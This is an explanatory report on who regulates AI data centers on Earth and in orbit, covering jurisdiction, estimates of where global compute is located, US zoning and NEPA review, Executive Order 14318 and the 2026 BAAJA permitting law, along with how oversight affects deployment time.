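# Who Regulates AI Data Centers, on Earth and in Orbit, and What Oversight Costs in Time

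## What an AI compute facility is and who can regulate it

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. In an AI data center, the servers carry chips specialized for artificial intelligence. Companies use these sites to train AI models, which means running huge amounts of data through the chips to produce a model, and to serve the finished models, which means answering requests from people and programs. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city. They also occupy land, affect local air and water, and depend on chips that few countries can supply, so several governments and many local bodies have some authority over them.

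The term "AI compute facility" covers both these sites and orbital data centers, which are groups of linked satellites that carry similar computers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that the power and cooling systems a large orbital facility would need are unproven, though three US companies had applied for licenses by April 2026.

### Chips, cooling and power

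The basic unit of an AI data center is the rack, a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The chips sit close together because they exchange data constantly.

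AI chips packed tightly into racks produce more heat than fans can remove. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Above that, operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a loop of water, and equipment outside the building releases the heat into the air. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water. Blowing air over refrigerator coils instead saves most of that water, so a builder's choice between the two can depend on whether it can get a water permit. Big sites are hard to hide because the outdoor equipment is large enough to identify on satellite images.

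A site's size is usually measured by its electrical power, the rate at which it uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that a traditional data center is typically 10 to 25 MW and that 100 MW is equivalent to the consumption of 100,000 households. Seattle uses about 1 GW on average.

At peak, the AI chips use about 41% of this power, and all the computing equipment, including the chips, uses about 71%. Epoch AI estimates that for every watt the AI chips draw at peak, the servers as a whole draw 1.53 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment raise that by 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the result by another 40%, for a total of 2.44 watts (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4).

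A figure in megawatts can therefore mean different things. The largest site in Epoch AI's database, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1,246 MW of "IT power", which counts only the computing equipment, in November 2026. Capacity for the whole facility is typically 20 to 50% higher, while average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW of IT power, or roughly 1 to 1.2 GW for the whole facility. A legal threshold of 1 GW might or might not apply to that site, depending on which measure the drafters chose.

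Training an AI model and serving it to users draw power differently. In training, thousands of chips work in step on one job, so their power demand rises and falls together. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports repeated swings of more than half a site's rated server load within a second. Serving produces a steadier load, and operators can spread it over many sites.

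Those sites can be far from their users when they run language models, according to Epoch AI. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 km from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Cruzes holds that serving has to stay near users, but Epoch AI's argument is stronger, at least for chatbots. A company can therefore serve users in one country from computers in another, and it can choose the other country for its lighter rules.

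### From empty land to a running facility

The steps below follow US practice. They overlap, and their order varies.

Builders start by looking for a site with available power. A landowner can refuse to sell, and the agency in charge of federal land can refuse permission to build there.

Land-use permission usually comes from a city or county, whose zoning code lists the uses allowed in each district. Fairfax County, Virginia, for example, defines data centers in its code and permits them in most commercial and industrial districts, according to the American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice*. Local officials can reject a project unless the state has taken that power from them, as West Virginia did when its legislature prohibited local regulation of data centers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that the legislature cited competition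 with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

An environmental review is a study of a project's likely effects that an authority must consider before it decides. The study itself cannot block the project, but the authority can refuse it after reading the study, and a court can block it if it finds the study inadequate. Separate air and water permits set binding limits. State agencies issue many of these permits under federal statutes such as the Clean Air Act (Congressional Research Service, *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*, 2025).

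Most builders want to connect to the grid and buy power from the local utility. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) describes how the utility checks whether the new demand would endanger supply in the few hours of the year when demand peaks, typically on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. If it would, the customer waits until new lines or power plants are built. Utilities delay connections more often than they refuse them, and the delay can last years. State regulators approve the utility's rates, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets.

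A builder can avoid the wait for grid power by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines, but that brings in other authorities. States approve the siting of most power plants, a new gas pipeline may need FERC approval, and a reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Chips and other computing hardware are the largest expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a facility typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for this hardware. The government that controls the chips' export can withhold a license for a facility abroad. Builders everywhere also depend on hardware supply, and the IEA expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to continue at least through the end of 2027.

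During construction, local inspectors can halt work that breaks the building code. Once the site is running, air regulators can enforce limits on its generators. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt of diesel generators could emit 100 tons of pollutants in a few hours. Major federal permit requirements apply at 100 tons a year, so data centers can in effect use diesel only in emergencies. Grid operators can also limit a site's power use. A 2025 Texas law requires data centers to join programs that reduce demand and to accept being disconnected first in a shortage.

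Large sites open in phases, and the operator may have to go back to the council, the air regulator and the utility for each expansion. By then the operator has spent billions of dollars on the site and cannot easily threaten to leave, so a local authority may have more bargaining power over the second phase than over the first.

### Four sources of authority

Apart from export licensing, every power in that sequence belongs to the country that hosts the site or to a body within it. The basis for this is the territorial principle in international law, under which a state may regulate what happens on its territory.

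The operator's home country can also claim jurisdiction. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on government request, wherever it is stored.

The country that controls the chips can block their export or attach conditions to their sale. This power matters in many countries because American chip designs dominate. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found US-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

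No state has territory in orbit, so a different rule applies to satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that has entered a satellite in its register, called the state of registry, keeps jurisdiction over it.

The country that hosts a facility, the operator's home country and the country that supplies the chips can all have authority over the same site. Suppose a Japanese company operates a 200 MW facility in Chile, fills it with US-designed chips and rents the computers to AI developers in several countries. Chilean authorities approved the building and can order it to use less water in a drought. Japan has no inspectors in Chile, but it can order the company's head office in Tokyo to report who rents large amounts of computing, and fine the company if it refuses. The United States granted an export license on the condition that certain customers never use the chips.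 If the operator breaks that condition, the United States can block its next chip purchase.

All three sets of rules apply at once and can conflict. If Japan demanded customer records that Chilean privacy law protected, the company would have to break one country's law unless the two governments reached an agreement. Richardson and colleagues caution that claiming jurisdiction does not by itself give a state control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. In this example, Chile has the most direct means of control because it can shut the site down. American influence is greatest before the chips ship and weakens afterwards, at least until the operator wants more chips.

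### What accountability means

A government can have power over a facility without the operator ever having to explain itself. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament or agency. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

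For data centers, this definition divides conveniently into four parts: who must answer, what they must disclose, who may judge, and what sanction follows. This division is adapted from Bovens, who wrote about public bodies in the European Union and whose own four questions include why the actor is obliged to answer.

An operator is accountable for its water use, for example, if it must report its consumption to a state agency every year, answer the agency's questions and pay a fine for excess use. If it only posts the figure on its website, it is transparent but not accountable. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because no particular body has to examine what the operator publishes.

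Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which concerns past conduct, from control, which can be exercised beforehand, as in a zoning vote or an export license. The difference affects construction time because a permit required before groundbreaking can delay a project, while a duty to report on a running facility rarely can.

Finding the right party to question is often difficult, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them, so complaints about turbine exhaust and about a dangerous AI model would have to go to different companies. Epoch AI notes that at other sites, outsiders often do not know for sure who uses the computers. The reverse problem, many eyes, arises when one company answers to several forums that judge it by different standards. Bovens also warns that overly rigorous control can turn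 organizations into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies".

### Deployment speed and the critical path

Deployment speed is the time from choosing a site to running the computers. Published figures often measure from a later point. The milestones Epoch AI tracks begin with the first work on the site, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so they exclude earlier time spent on permits.

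Delays of months matter to builders because the field moves quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. On that trend, a facility designed to match the record but opened ten months late would have half the IT power of the new record holder.

Oversight delays a project only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. For example, a project might need 12 months for permits and environmental review, then 24 months for construction, while its grid connection takes 48 months from the same starting day. The buildings would be ready after 36 months and stand idle for a year, so the review could take twice as long without delaying the opening. If the builder installed gas turbines that could supply power after 30 months, the site would open at month 36, and each extra month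 of review would delay the opening by a month.

The grid often delays data centers in practice. Lawson and colleagues write that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center. On-site gas may not avoid the delay, since the IEA finds that turbines are scarce and that a reliable on-site supply requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. If a builder does get turbines early, the air permit and the land-use vote matter more to the schedule.

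Accountability and speed conflict when waiting for a required approval delays the project, most sharply under a moratorium, which temporarily halts approvals or construction. They need not conflict if the review runs alongside a longer wait, or if the operator becomes accountable after the facility opens.

Some obligations can shorten the wait. A data center that agrees to cut its demand in peak hours may connect sooner, because the utility may not have to build new lines or plants first. In Texas, the forecast of peak demand for summer 2026 was 3.7 GW below the previous summer's peak because grid operators can now curtail more data centers in an emergency. But Google has said that the reliability needed by services such as Search and Maps, and by cloud customers in health care, limits how far a given site can cut back.

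## Where AI compute is located and whose law reaches it

No public register lists the world's AI chips by country. Researchers either count the places where customers can rent AI chips or estimate how much computing power each country has. The European Union is roughly level with the United States in the number of these places but far behind in estimated computing power.

### Counting cloud regions

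Public cloud providers rent computers on demand to anyone who pays. Each provider groups its data centers into "cloud regions", clusters of linked sites near a named city, and customers choose the region where their work runs. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists every region that six large providers, three American and three Chinese, offered in October 2023, and the Nvidia AI chips that customers could rent in each region.

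Researchers found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries; most countries have none. Thirty of the 39 had AI chips. Seventeen of those had the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip, or the A100 from 2020. The researchers call these 17 countries the "Compute North" because the newer chips suit training. The other 13, the "Compute South", had only the V100 from 2017, which is more useful for running finished models. A later Oxford survey found AI chips in about 33 countries, 24 of which had chips fit for training.

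The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* also reports 187 regions in 39 economies, but these figures come from a 2023 pilot that matches the Oxford census, so they don't independently confirm it. The full version covers nine providers that together receive over 70% of global public cloud spending. Like the census, it records which chips a region offers but not how many.

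The census counts a cloud region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, which explains why the EU ranks so well. EU countries had 29 regions and the United States had 27. (The paper gives an EU total of 34, which matches its country figures only if Norway, Switzerland and Turkey are included.) When Lehdonvirta and colleagues looked at chip types, they found AI chips in 22 US regions and nine EU regions, and the H100 in eight US regions and one EU region. China had 27 regions with AI chips, but none offered the H100.

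These gaps would probably be wider if measured by number of chips. Experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably hold more chips of any given type, but none could or would give numbers, which providers treat as highly confidential. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and the clusters that companies such as Meta build for their own use.

### Estimating computing power

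Estimates of capacity usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by an H100's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the newest estimate by country, reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic production. Customs records work well here because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's figures, shows the annual American share rising from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

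An older method adds up known AI clusters. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* uses Epoch AI's cluster data to put the United States at about 75%, China at 14 to 15% and the EU below 5%. Electricity use is spread more evenly because it covers data centers of every kind. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites IEA figures of 45% for the United States, 25% for China and 15% for Europe.

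| What is counted | United States | China | EU or Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | 22% | 27% | 9% |
| Electricity used by all data centers, 2024 (Qu and colleagues) | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Computing power of known AI clusters (NDTV) | 75% | 14–15% | under 5% |
| AI computing power supplied, 2022 to mid-2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | – |

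China's figure is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems, and China discloses little. Smuggling also makes the customs data less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

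Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips used remotely abroad. That would be 16% of Stanford's world total, if the two figures refer to about the same date. A separate estimate of the compute needed to train and run China's AI models gave nearly the same number, though ChinaTalk trusts that second estimate only to within a factor of ten.

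Europe has a small share of the world's AI computing power by every estimate. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than a single cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031 and China will have 15%.

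Most public figures for the Gulf states describe plans. In the 2023 census, Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had eight cloud regions in total, and only one, in Saudi Arabia, offered any of the chips the researchers tracked. According to Epoch AI's customs estimate, all countries except the United States and China have received about 18% of the computing power supplied since 2022. That figure is a rough ceiling on the Gulf's present share, since it also covers Europe, Japan, India, Malaysia and many others.

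Rankings that mix existing and planned sites can greatly overstate a country's current compute. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford's figure for the whole world. The ranking draws on Epoch AI's cluster database, which also lists planned clusters, so the total probably includes facilities that do not yet exist.

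### Three levels of compute sovereignty

A country can have sovereignty over AI compute at three levels (territory, ownership and chip supply), and the United States leads at all three. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total, and Stanford HAI notes that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

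Most other countries that host AI compute have sovereignty over it mainly because it is on their territory. China can control a site at every level, but only by accepting lower performance. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

These levels leave out the customer. According to NDTV, the Chinese company ByteDance uses 36,000 advanced AI chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. China can give orders to ByteDance even though the chips are in Malaysia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

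### How far American law reaches

Richardson and colleagues studied 775 projects outside the United States to see how often the host country and the operator's home country differ. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, checked the sources by hand and recorded who operated each project. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Across all projects, Chinese companies' share of value was 5%, and that of companies from the host country was 11%.

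The remaining 36% had no identified operator, partly because many projects were only planned. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran about three-quarters by value. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. The sample may also underrepresent ordinary commercial data centers, because the search question asked about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies.

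The researchers use these figures to estimate how much of the world's compute American law might reach. They start with an industry estimate that 54% of data center capacity is in the United States and add 48% of the other 46%, which gives 76%. Replacing the 48% with the 56% share for AI projects gives 80%.

Epoch AI's figure of 72% is a better starting point for AI than the 54%, which covers data centers in general. China has 10 of the remaining 28 percentage points. Applying the 56% share for American operators to the other 18 adds about 10 points, for a total of 82%. If American operators also ran every AI project whose operator is unknown, the total would be 87%. Applying the 56% to all 28 points would give 88%, but it would count over half of China's compute as American-run. In every case, most of the compute that US law reaches is in the US.

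The United States' power to give orders abroad is more limited. The main existing law is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid warrant or similar order. It also lets the United States sign agreements, as it has with Britain and Australia, that allow investigators in each country to request data directly from the other's providers. In some cases, a provider can ask a US court to cancel an order that would force it to break a partner country's law.

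An American prosecutor with a warrant under the act could obtain a suspect's files from a US-run data center in Frankfurt, but could not use the act to limit a customer's computing, require a report on every large training run or shut the site down. The 82% is therefore the share over which the United States has a legal basis for making rules, and it would still have to write the rules for most of these purposes. Richardson and colleagues expect it would also have to negotiate with the host countries, as it has done over data since the CLOUD Act.

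A country that spends heavily on a domestic data center to gain independence may still have an operator that is subject to US authority. Countries can avoid American operators. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had over $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. But US export licensing can still affect these projects if they use American chips.

### Virginia, Texas and New York

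Most AI compute is in the United States, so the states and localities that host it have unusual influence. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) gives July 2026 figures from Cleanview, a research company that tracks large data centers of all kinds.

| State | Operating sites | Operating MW | Planned sites | Planned MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 371 | 17,378 | 438 | 36,406 |
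| Texas | 129 | 7,036 | 241 | 98,633 |
| New York | 9 | 205 | 25 | 9,797 |

Virginia has by far the most capacity today, but its sites are mostly small, averaging 47 MW, and the largest has 243 MW. Planned sites in Texas average about 409 MW, and the largest would have 7,650 MW, more than all the state's operating sites combined. Planned capacity is twice operating capacity in Virginia, 14 times in Texas and 48 times in New York. New York's governor paused state environmental permits for large sites in July 2026 for up to a year.

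The planned figures include speculative projects, many of which will never be built. A builder may pursue several sites at once and keep only the one that gets power first. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, the Texas plans would cost roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion if they were all AI facilities. The five largest cloud companies expect to spend a little over $600 billion on infrastructure worldwide in 2026, so the Texas plans alone would equal at least five years of that spending.

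Even serious projects may not get electricity. The audit commission of Virginia's legislature concluded that building enough infrastructure to meet half of the state's unconstrained power demand would be "very difficult to achieve". Operating megawatts are therefore a better guide than planned megawatts to what a state's regulators can affect now. Planned megawatts are still useful for showing where companies hope to build and how many applications officials may have to handle.

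### What drives siting

Companies weigh power, network connections, taxes and regulation differently when they choose data center sites. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract companies' reasons for choosing sites from company reports, policy documents and news coverage. It found that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly where regulation and tax incentives favor them, while Google and Meta look for renewable energy and good network connections. Amazon spreads its sites most widely, following demand and existing infrastructure.

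These findings depend on what companies and journalists wrote, and a company may prefer to talk about renewable energy rather than tax breaks. The study covers only six firms, all American, so its estimate that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific will host over 90% of projected AI compute describes those firms' plans and leaves out Chinese companies.

Chen and colleagues also divided the data centers' projected electricity demand in 2030 by each area's generating capacity. The ratio approaches 0.5 in Ireland and is between 0.2 and 0.3 in Virginia, but stays below 0.1 in Texas. They treat a ratio above 0.25 as a sign that an area may need new transmission lines or extra supply at peak times. So companies keep concentrating in some places where the grid is already strained.

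Rules in the host country can also hold projects back. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied. The most common causes were political or regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. In the Netherlands, where a quarter of projects had setbacks, environmental regulation was a persistent obstacle.

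Qu and colleagues modeled what would happen if companies built new data centers wherever resources were best and sent computing work there over fiber-optic cables. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 areas, accounting for energy, water, land and network access. They then used a model to select sites for 2030 by minimizing total annual cost plus a penalty for each unit of capacity left without power. They ran the model under 36 combinations of data center growth and climate policy.

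Response times limit how far some AI computing can be from its users. In the model, most services must respond within 100 milliseconds, including 5 for processing. Each kilometer of cable adds 0.010 milliseconds to the round trip, and cables run about 1.2 times the straight-line distance, so the maximum distance is (100 − 5) / (0.010 × 1.2), or about 7,900 km. Some work, such as training, can be done anywhere, while 5% of computing, such as controlling robots, has to stay local.

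If companies and utilities only expanded power supply near existing hubs, 10 to 15% of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Moving the computing would bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online and cut construction costs by 44 to 47%. In the slow-growth scenario, the cost would fall from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt of computing equipment.

The comparison is with data centers that build their own power plants to avoid the queue, which is expensive, and the costs exclude servers and chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, which would add about $30 per watt to both figures. The total would then fall by about 17%, from $47.70 to $39.60 per watt. Opening earlier could be worth more to a builder than the savings on construction.

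All these gains depend on governments removing barriers to data flows and to data centers that serve other countries. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their model omits data security and energy security. In practice, a government may require sensitive data to stay in the country, and the United States may refuse an export license for the chips. China can avoid the problem by moving computing within its own borders, as it does under its national hub plan.

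Relocation would also change who has authority over the facilities. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity would come from the United States and Europe, and Canada would receive between 29% and 47% of the total, depending on how fast demand grows. Canadian provinces would decide on land and water use for data centers that mainly serve Americans, while the US government would still claim jurisdiction over any American operator. Total emissions from new data centers would fall by 38%, but those in the Middle East and North Africa would rise by 29.4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. People there would have no vote in the countries whose demand caused the increase.

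## Land-use permission and environmental review in the United States

In the United States, a city or county usually decides whether a data center can be built on a given site. The federal government is involved only when a project needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money. Since 2025, the president and Congress have sped up federal reviews and made them harder to challenge in court, but New York State and some cities and counties have paused approvals while they write new rules.

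### From zoning to federal review

Suppose a company wants to build a 300 MW data center on farmland. It first checks the county's zoning code. If the code allows data centers in that district, the company can build "by right", which means that county staff approve plans that meet fixed standards. Otherwise the company has to apply for a special permit or a zoning change. County planners study the application, a planning commission holds a public hearing, and the elected board votes. The board can refuse the application or approve it with conditions, such as noise limits and a minimum distance from homes.

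A public hearing is residents' main chance to question the builder, but a project built by right may not have one. A county that takes data centers off its list of by-right uses therefore gives residents a say in later projects.

The company also needs air and water permits, mostly from state agencies. Some states, including New York and California, require state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it.

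The federal counterpart of those state laws is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969. It requires federal agencies to assess "major federal actions" that may significantly affect the environment and to consider alternatives, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Role of Categorical Exclusions in Achieving Net-Zero by 2050* explains. A private data center on private land is not in itself a federal action. The US Code's definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4336e. Definitions*, excludes non-federal projects with little or no federal funding or involvement.

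However, if the company wants to fill wetlands on the farmland, it may need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which has to comply with NEPA before granting one. The company might avoid federal review altogether by moving the building away from the wetlands. Two data centers of the same size can therefore face very different federal scrutiny because one site has a stream or marsh.

NEPA has three levels of review. The lightest is a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that an agency has found normally has no significant effect on the environment, and does not require a full study. If no exclusion fits and the effects are uncertain or minor, the agency prepares an environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it prepares an environmental impact statement. Federal law allows one year and 75 pages for an assessment, and two years and 150 pages for an impact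 statement, or 300 pages for an unusually complex project, according to ESA's *Permitting Policy Tracker*. An agency that finds serious harm can still approve the project if other laws allow it, because NEPA governs only how the agency reaches its decision.

A large project may need decisions from several federal agencies. FAST-41, part of a 2015 transportation law, coordinates those decisions. For each "covered project", the agencies agree on a single timetable for all their reviews and permits and post it on the public Permitting Dashboard. A project usually qualifies if it needs NEPA review and will cost more than $200 million. Builders can complain to a federal office when an agency falls behind, but each agency still applies its own legal standards, and FAST-41 has no effect on county zoning votes.

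### Executive Order 14318 and the order it replaced

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14318* on July 23, 2025, to speed up federal permits for AI data centers and the equipment they depend on. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference (running finished models), simulation or generating synthetic data. "Covered components" include power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, chips and networking equipment, along with the factories that make them.

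Only a "qualifying project" gets the order's benefits. A data center or component project qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electric load;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The $500 million spending test makes little difference to data centers, because any facility that meets the order's definition adds more than 100 MW and so qualifies automatically. At Epoch AI's typical cost, a 100 MW AI data center would also cost nearly $3 billion. The spending test matters for component projects such as a gas pipeline or a turbine factory, which may use little electricity.

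The order gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects. A 2023 change to NEPA, summarized in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, lets agencies use each other's exclusions. The order also directed the council, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to work with agencies on new exclusions.

The order also limited when federal funding triggers NEPA review. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the government lacks substantial control over the project, and the aid alone does not trigger NEPA. A builder could receive $1.9 billion in federal loans for a $4 billion data center without a NEPA review of the loans. The order also asked the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives to qualifying projects, so federal support for data centers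 could increase even as fewer of them undergo review.

Under the order, qualifying projects that still need federal approval can use FAST-41 in two stages. The Permitting Council, which runs the program, can first list a project on the Dashboard as a "transparency project" with a public schedule, then move it to full covered status. To replace individual reviews with general ones, the order directed wildlife agencies to assess together the next ten years of common construction activities on federal sites, and the Army to consider a nationwide permit for work in wetlands and waterways. It also directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its regulations and find polluted industrial sites that builders could reuse.

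Under the order, the Interior and Energy departments are also to offer federal sites to builders, and the Defense Department can lease land on military bases through competition. The next day, the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Using federal land could let builders avoid county opposition, because local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property, though whether it binds private tenants there is less settled.

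An earlier order, Executive Order 14141, also provided for leasing federal land for AI. President Biden signed it six days before leaving office in January 2025, and it told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each for very large AI data centers. It differed from the later order mainly in its conditions. Builders had to bring enough new clean power to match a site's needs, and pay the full cost of building and running the facility so that other customers' electricity prices would not rise. They also had to meet labor standards, buy a share of their chips from American factories and evaluate the national security risks of AI models developed on the sites.

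Order 14318 revoked these lease conditions without replacing them with a comparable list. It requires leases on military bases to support the Defense Department's energy, workforce and mission needs, and agencies can still write terms into individual leases. But companies and the public no longer know in advance what the government will require in return for the use of public land. The government also gave up an unusually direct form of control. As a landlord, it can require clean power or safety tests without a new regulation, and a company that breaks its lease can lose the site.

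The order has a limited direct effect on most data centers. It speeds up federal decisions that many projects on private land don't need, and it cannot change a statute or overrule a county board. Its indirect effect through power lines and pipelines may be larger, because these more often cross federal land or need federal approval.

### The Supreme Court and Congress limit NEPA

The Supreme Court had narrowed NEPA two months earlier, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A federal appeals court had thrown out the railway's approval, partly because the agency that granted it had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the railway.

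Under the ruling, judges must now defer substantially to an agency's choices about how deeply to study an effect and which alternatives to consider. Agencies also no longer have to study the effects of separate projects they do not regulate, even foreseeable ones. An agency reviewing a power line to a data center could rely on this to leave out pollution from a gas plant that another company might build nearby. The Court added that a flaw in a study does not necessarily require a judge to cancel the approval.

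Congress went much further in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the president signed on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate had passed it 62 to 33. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) describes how the law cuts back NEPA at each stage, beginning with which projects need a review. It excludes many federal loans and grants from review, so part of what Order 14318 had done by presumption is now in statute. When a review is required, the agency must choose alternatives that fit the builder's goals, so if a company wants a data center in a particular county, the agency may no longer need to compare it with a site elsewhere.

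The law keeps the limits of one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement but makes them easier to enforce. After the review, agencies that took part generally have 90 days to decide on outstanding permits, and other agencies have 120, according to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). A project that needs an impact statement should therefore have its federal decisions within about 28 months of the start of the review. Extensions require the builder's consent, and the builder can go to court if the agency is late, according to National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*.

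The biggest change will be to lawsuits against projects. Opponents have 150 days to sue after an agency publishes its authorization, down from up to six years in most NEPA cases and two years for FAST-41 projects. Only people who commented during the review and allege direct harm can bring a NEPA claim, and they must file it in a federal appeals court.

Even a successful NEPA claim will no longer stop construction. Before December 2026, if neighbors proved that the Corps had ignored flood risk when it approved a data center on wetlands, a judge could cancel the permit and halt work until the Corps corrected its study. Under the new law, the judge sends the study back with a schedule of no more than 180 days, but the permit remains valid and the company keeps building, so the foundations may be finished before the Corps has properly studied the flood risk. Opponents can still seek a preliminary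 injunction if they show a likely violation of another federal law and irreparable harm.

The law also protects permits from later governments. Agencies cannot revoke or reopen a permit in effect on or after November 6, 2026, except in narrow cases, such as a violation or urgent danger to life or the environment. If an agency revokes or reopens a permit in bad faith, the builder can recover up to half of its construction costs. Together with the limits on lawsuits, these protections make the original decision more important, because the public has fewer ways to correct a bad one.

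States lose some power under the same law. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets a state refuse to certify a federally permitted project that would harm its waters, which can stop the project. BAAJA limits the state's review to water quality and requires stronger evidence for a refusal. The EPA announced a rule on December 2 with a similar limit. On November 19, the day the Senate passed the bill, protesters in Brooklyn asked Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to preserve New York's power to deny these certificates, as El Diario NY's *Vecinos de Brooklyn piden a Hakeem Jeffries frenar la reforma* (2026) reports.

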